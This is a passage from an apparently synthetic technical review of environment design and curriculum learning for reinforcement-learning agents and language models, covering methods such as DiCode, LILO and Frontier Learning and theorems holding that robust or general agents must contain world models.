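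Varying the instruction also helps to distinguish between goals. If the same rooms come with different instructions, a student that always goes to the nearest ball fails whenever the instruction specifies something else, and so incurs regret. But the instruction can still leave things out. In one test problem, the agent is told to face a square, but the task becomes impossible if it unlocks a certain door to reach one of the squares. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured success on such problems but did not test whether the students had learned proxy goals.

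### Environments written as code

All these spaces have parameters that someone chose in advance. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model writes each level for the survival game Craftax as a Python program. The method, DiCode, repeats four steps.

1. It picks a stored level that the student solves at least half the time, and whose existing variants the student solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability.
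2. The language model receives a description of that level and the student's success rates, and describes a new level in words.
3. It then writes the program, which can change the map, the student's starting equipment and rules such as how much damage monsters do. The program also names the game achievements that make up the goal.
4. The student plays briefly to check that the program runs.

That last check catches crashes but doesn't show that the goal is reachable. If the student never succeeds, the level's learnability stays at 0. The game engine, which the language model can't alter, detects the achievements and so determines when the student has reached the goal.

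DiCode also adds a bonus for reaching a level's goal, usually twice the student's recent average return in the ordinary game. Without the bonus, students collected Craftax's many small rewards for things like eating and gathering wood instead of pursuing the goal. The language model then couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the student was ignoring.

The final test, after 2 billion training steps, used 1,024 unseen worlds from the ordinary game. The table gives returns averaged over eight runs for DiCode and ordinary training, and over five for each altered version.

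| Training | Average return |
|---|---|
| DiCode | **48.6** |
| With parent levels chosen at random | 46.4 |
| With a language model about a third the size | 45.9 |
| With a language model about an eighth the size | 44.4 |
| Language model chooses only the goals | 42.8 |
| Ordinary training, no curriculum | 41.6 |
| Language model sees neither the parent level nor the success rates | 41.1 |

DiCode's students defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while students trained with the other methods never did. Choosing parent levels at random reduced DiCode's rate to 0.6% but barely lowered the average return.

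Ordinary training was the strongest competitor, so PLR, sampling for learnability and domain randomization did not improve on it here. Those methods could choose only the random seeds that determine the terrain, while DiCode could give the student a sword or weaken the monsters. The comparison therefore tests DiCode's wider space of levels at least as much as its method of choosing among them. However, the wider space did not help on its own, since the language model was useless without information about the student.

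DiCode still can't create mechanics that the game engine doesn't support, and each new game needs its own programming interface. Learnability scores are too high for levels decided by chance, so the paper suggests also measuring how quickly the success rate is changing.

### Choosing problems for language models

Researchers now use similar selection rules when they train language models by reinforcement learning, for example on mathematics questions. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

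(reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / spread of the rewards

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the numerator is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every numerator is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove that most existing methods fail on questions that the model always or never answers correctly. Their method prioritizes questions with high learnability, the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1. They report higher final accuracy across several models and datasets, and in some cases training took a third as many steps.

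As the model improves, a fixed set of questions runs out of useful ones. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds ACCEL's level buffer and edits, with a few random levels mixed in. Each level is a configuration of a program that generates puzzles. For a number puzzle, for example, the level sets how many numbers the model may combine and how large they can be. Each puzzle has a correct answer that a program can check, so neither the solution nor the reward depends on human judgment.

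The table gives accuracy on settings held out from training, averaged over four runs. The models were small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Training steps | Frontier learning | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, first model | 200 | **50.9%** | 44.7% |
| Number puzzle, second model | 200 | **39.2%** | 33.8% |
| Box-pushing puzzle | 200 | **45.2%** | 41.1% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 200 | **34.7%** | 31.0% |
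| Dice probabilities | 500 | **71.8%** | 33.3% |
| Largest island in a grid | 500 | **73.7%** | 52.0% |

In the dice task, replaying high-scoring settings from a fixed buffer gave no higher accuracy than choosing among them at random (31.2% versus 31.9%). Adding random new settings to the replay raised accuracy only to 33.5%, while adding altered copies raised it to 62.5%. As with ACCEL, most of the gain came from altering levels that had already proved useful.

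### Medium difficulty and worst-case regret

Faro and colleagues call their score regret, but it mostly selects problems of medium difficulty. A problem scores 0 if every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed. If the model succeeds with probability p and makes n attempts, the expected score is

1 − (1 − p)^n − p

With two attempts, this equals p(1 − p), which is learnability. As n grows, it approaches 1 − p for any problem the model can sometimes solve. This limit is the true regret if some policy always solves the problem.

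| Success rate | True regret | Score, 2 attempts | Score, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.19 | **0.65** |
| 50% | 0.50 | **0.25** | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A regret-maximizing teacher would start at the top of this table, whereas a teacher using either score would start near the middle. Starting near the middle is better for fast learning, but the robustness guarantee requires the teacher to supply the highest-regret levels. Kinetix, DiCode and the language-model methods therefore all lack this guarantee.

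On the dice problems, frontier learning reached 71.8% accuracy overall but only 20.7% on the hardest group of settings. Every dice problem has a correct answer, so the natural benchmark is perfect accuracy, which puts the model's worst-case regret at 0.79 or more. The method's stated objective is average accuracy over all settings, so it wasn't designed to reduce worst-case regret.

Replay methods that use estimated regret, such as those in ATLAS, target the worst case more directly, but adding a diversity score makes them less focused on it. Widening the level space also makes a strong guarantee harder to obtain, because a policy's worst-case regret is its maximum regret over all levels. Adding levels can only raise that maximum or leave it unchanged, and a single new level with a large irreducible regret is enough to raise it.

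## What theorems about robust agents require of training

A wider level space makes low worst-case regret harder to reach, but an agent that reached it would have to have learned more. Two theorems support this, both concluding that an agent with low regret across enough different situations must have learned a *world model*, which can be used to predict the results of an action. Both hold for any architecture and training method. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) varies the environment, while *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goal.

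Each proof gives a procedure for reconstructing the model from the agent's choices alone, so the policy must contain the information needed to reconstruct it.

### Changing the environment's causes

Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The network can also be used to predict the effects of *interventions*, which change a variable from outside. For instance, rain and wet bridges usually occur together, but hosing down a bridge doesn't make it rain.

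The agent makes a single decision and receives a payoff, or *utility*. The theorem makes four main assumptions.

- The agent's regret is at most δ after every *local intervention*, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred.
- The decision doesn't affect any variable that in turn affects the utility.
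- No single policy is best for every distribution of the variables, since otherwise the agent would never need to adapt.

If δ is 0, the agent's policies determine every arrow and every probability upstream of the utility, even those between variables the agent never observes. If δ is small, errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missed. The theorem covers "almost all" environments, excluding only finely tuned ones, such as an environment where a variable changes how much the utility fluctuates but never its average.

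An invented example shows how the proof works. A robot chooses between a bridge, which earns 1 if it is dry and 0 if it is wet, and a detour, which always earns 0.6. Rain makes the bridge wet with an unknown probability w. To find w, we tell the robot that it will certainly rain, and that with probability 1 − q someone will keep the bridge dry. The bridge is then worth 1 − qw on average. At q = 0 the robot should cross the bridge. As q rises, it should switch to the detour when 1 − qw falls to 0.6. If it switches at q = 0.5, then 1 − 0.5w = 0.6, so w = 0.8.

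A similar gamble without rain might show that the bridge is then wet only 10% of the time, so rain must be a cause of the wet bridge. Repeating the procedure identifies the causes of rain, and then their causes.

If the robot is imperfect and its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.44 and q = 0.56, so the estimate of w could be anything from 0.71 to 0.91.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after any of these interventions. This holds for any utility that depends on the modelled variables, so the model doesn't determine what the agent pursues.

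### Changing the goal

The 2025 theorem applies to an environment that stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy.

Goals replace the reward function. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable.

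Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let P̂ be the estimate that the procedure extracts from the policy. For n above 1, the printed bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most √(0.32/90), or about 0.06.

The procedure gives the agent goals that can be met in either of two ways. Suppose a jump succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent can meet the goal by pressing a red button and then succeeding in at most k of 50 jumps, or by pressing a blue button and then succeeding in more than k. This takes 101 steps, one for the button and two for each jump (getting into position and the outcome). The button press shows which alternative the agent is pursuing.

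| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | What the agent must press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Blue |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Red |

Pressing red at k = 39 would give the agent only 71% of the best achievable chance of success, but δ = 0.1 requires 90%. The switch must therefore come at k = 40, so the estimate, 40/50, is exactly right. The bound of 0.06 is looser because the formula must hold for every value of P and δ.

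The theorem's error bound can be too loose to show that an agent has learned about a rare event. With P = 0.001 and the same n and δ, the permitted error is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. If P is 0 or 1, however, the permitted error is zero.

Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be learned about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

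### A bound that holds in every case

Nobody seems to have compared what these theorems assume with what environment design provides, so the comparison has to be inferred from the literature on each.

Both theorems assume a bound on regret that covers every intervention or every goal. A minimax-regret policy would provide such a bound over the level space if its worst-case regret were small. But existing methods mostly use estimated regret, and their guarantees apply only at an equilibrium that training may not reach. In tests by Mediratta and colleagues, ACCEL's students solved the hand-built Labyrinth 73% of the time and Maze 79%. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* reports a nearly perfect overall solve rate for ACCEL, but as an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest quarter of the scores, the ones that matter for a worst-case bound.

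*World Models in Pieces* (2026) makes a related objection to the goals theorem, that general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks. It therefore bounds the model's error separately for each transition, using only goals on which the agent's failure rate is low. It also treats strong performance on short goals as better evidence for a model than weak performance on very long ones.

The proof in the 2025 paper requires the agent to be competent at only n of the composite goals. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about its model. A simplified procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

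This suggests that an agent with low average regret may have a good model on average. It doesn't show that the model is accurate in the rare levels where a robust agent would need it. The test environment was also far simpler than most simulators.

### Walls that vary and physics that doesn't

The original intervention theorem does not apply to mazes, because every move changes the agent's position and so affects its reward. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction mainly simplified the proof. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

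A larger gap remains because the theorem requires interventions on every variable that affects the utility, while a teacher can change only the parameters the designer provides. In the maze, these are the walls, the start and the goal. The teacher can't change the physics, so a forward move always covers one tile and a left turn always turns the agent left.

Suppose two students each pass a side passage, reach a dead end and have to go back. One remembers that the passage is four moves back, while the other remembers what it looks like and watches for it. Both get back to it equally fast in every maze, so they have the same regret on every level in Θ, and a teacher that selects levels by regret cannot favour either.

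If the floor is icy and each move covers two tiles, the student that watches reaches the passage after two moves and stops, while the student that counts makes four moves and overshoots. Either student could achieve zero regret in every ordinary maze without learning what happens when the length of a move changes.

If the designer made the length of a move a parameter, the student that counts moves would have high regret on icy levels. A regret-maximizing teacher could then supply those levels until the student learned to watch for the passage or to measure its first move. Separating the cheese from the dish has a similar effect. It intervenes on one of two variables that had always occurred together, so a student with low regret afterwards must have learned which one produces the reward.

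Varying only the walls also gives the student little causal structure to learn. A random generator places each wall without regard to most of the others, so few walls are causally related. The student has to learn how walls affect its own movement, but it can do that through fixed responses such as turning when the way is blocked.

The theorems also don't specify how many levels a designer needs or how often each should appear. Causal Incentives (2024) states in its slides on the 2024 result that rich training distributions encourage agents to learn causal models, but leaves "concrete data implications" to future work. Even a rich level space doesn't guarantee success, because an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, as Richens and Everitt point out.

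### One goal or many

Most environment design uses a single reward function. In the maze, the goal's position varies, so a student may learn to reach any tile, but each of these goals has a depth of 1. The bound in the goals theorem doesn't apply at n = 1, and the negative result covers only goals for the next step. Reaching a distant tile is a depth-1 goal that takes more than one step, so neither result settles what the student has to know.

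A policy for one goal may contain little information about the environment. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that picks one action per state is one of 5²⁰ possibilities, so it carries at most about 46 bits of information. The environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Many of them may be zero, but a single policy still can't, in general, encode them all accurately.

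Deeper goals could reveal much more, even in a plain maze. Suppose the agent's goal is either to turn left now and later step from tile A onto tile B, or to turn right now and later attempt the same step and be blocked. Only the second option is possible if there is a wall at B, and only the first if there isn't. A deterministic agent with any chance of success must therefore turn the correct way, and repeating this test for every pair of neighbouring tiles would produce a complete map.

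But a student that has just entered a new maze hasn't seen most of the walls and couldn't answer. The theorem assumes that the agent has learned one fixed, fully visible environment. Treating all the mazes as one large environment, with the walls as part of its state, wouldn't satisfy the premises either, because the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other and no action leads from one maze to another.

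*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of these restrictions. The extended theorem covers partially visible environments and agents that choose at random. For random agents in fully visible environments, it requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the red and blue buttons, succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and reveal nothing about the odds. The guarantee is also weaker, with the permitted error in the 50-jump example rising from 0.06 to about 0.10.

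Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals. Each either-or goal in the original proof, written out in full, lists all 2⁵⁰ possible orders of successful and failed jumps, whereas each goal in the new proof has only two alternatives. These goals are still far from those used in ordinary maze training. Methods that vary the instruction, such as ATLAS, come closer, but their instructions usually name objects to visit and don't require the student to repeat one particular transition many times.

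Training on more goals wouldn't make up for keeping the environment's dynamics fixed. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, if two variables always change in the same time step, an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing whether one causes the other. It needs that knowledge when an intervention can change one of them separately.

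### Working out which level it is

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which intervention has occurred, whereas a student in a maze has to work out which level it is in. They argue that this assumption doesn't weaken their conclusion, because an agent that is robust without the information would still be robust if it received the information and ignored it. The theorem therefore applies to that agent too.

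The reply holds only if the agent has low regret, and irreducible regret can make that impossible. If the level space includes the coin-flip levels, for example, the worst-case regret is at least 0.5, and the theorems, like the guarantee about the student's goal, then imply little about the other levels.

Where the student can find out which level it is in, it has to remember. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that isn't told which environment it has entered. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and every near-optimal policy is likely to pass through that state. If the agent falls short of the best return by less than

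½ × ρ × γ^T × gap

in each environment, then the contents of its memory in that state must differ between the two. Here ρ is the minimum probability of reaching the state, T is the latest step at which that happens, and the gap is the least that a wrong action costs.

For example, two mazes might lead to identical junctions but require opposite turns, with earlier views that distinguish the mazes. If the student is certain to reach the junction by step 10, a wrong turn reduces its return by 0.5 and γ is 0.995, the threshold is about 0.24. If the student is within 0.05 of optimal in both mazes, the theorem implies that someone who saw only its memory at the junction could identify the maze correctly at least 89% of the time.

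An agent can meet this requirement by remembering one fact, "turn left" or "turn right", without having a model of how the maze works. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can approximately recover the transition probabilities from memory, but their proof needs the added assumption that the memory is good enough to predict the values of extra test goals about the next state. Ordinary maze training does not include these goals.

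### Looking for the model

As of October 2026, no one seems to have tested for world models in agents trained by environment design. The closest work on mazes, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), identified parts of transformers that appeared to represent the maze, then changed those representations to check that they affected the networks' behaviour. But it did not use a regret-based teacher to choose the training mazes.

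That paper also uses "world model" slightly differently, to mean an internal representation that reflects the structure of a maze, whereas Richens and colleagues define it as a prediction of what each action will lead to. A network could represent where the walls are without encoding what would happen if it walked into one. The goals theorem shows only that a capable agent's policy contains the information needed for prediction. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the agent uses this information to plan.

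*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) connects environment design with world models more directly, by training the world model itself. The training objective is to minimize the maximum regret, over all level parameters and reward functions, of the policy that is optimal inside the model. The objective therefore varies both the environment and the task, as the two theorems do between them. However, the designer builds in the world model, so the method can't show whether an ordinary student would develop one.

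The extraction procedure from the goals theorem would be difficult to apply to an ordinary maze student because the student has no input for a new goal. An experiment based on the intervention theorem would be easier, since a researcher could change the length of a move or swap the controls and measure the student's regret. If the student adapted without retraining, that would be evidence that it had learned more about the maze's physics than its training levels required.
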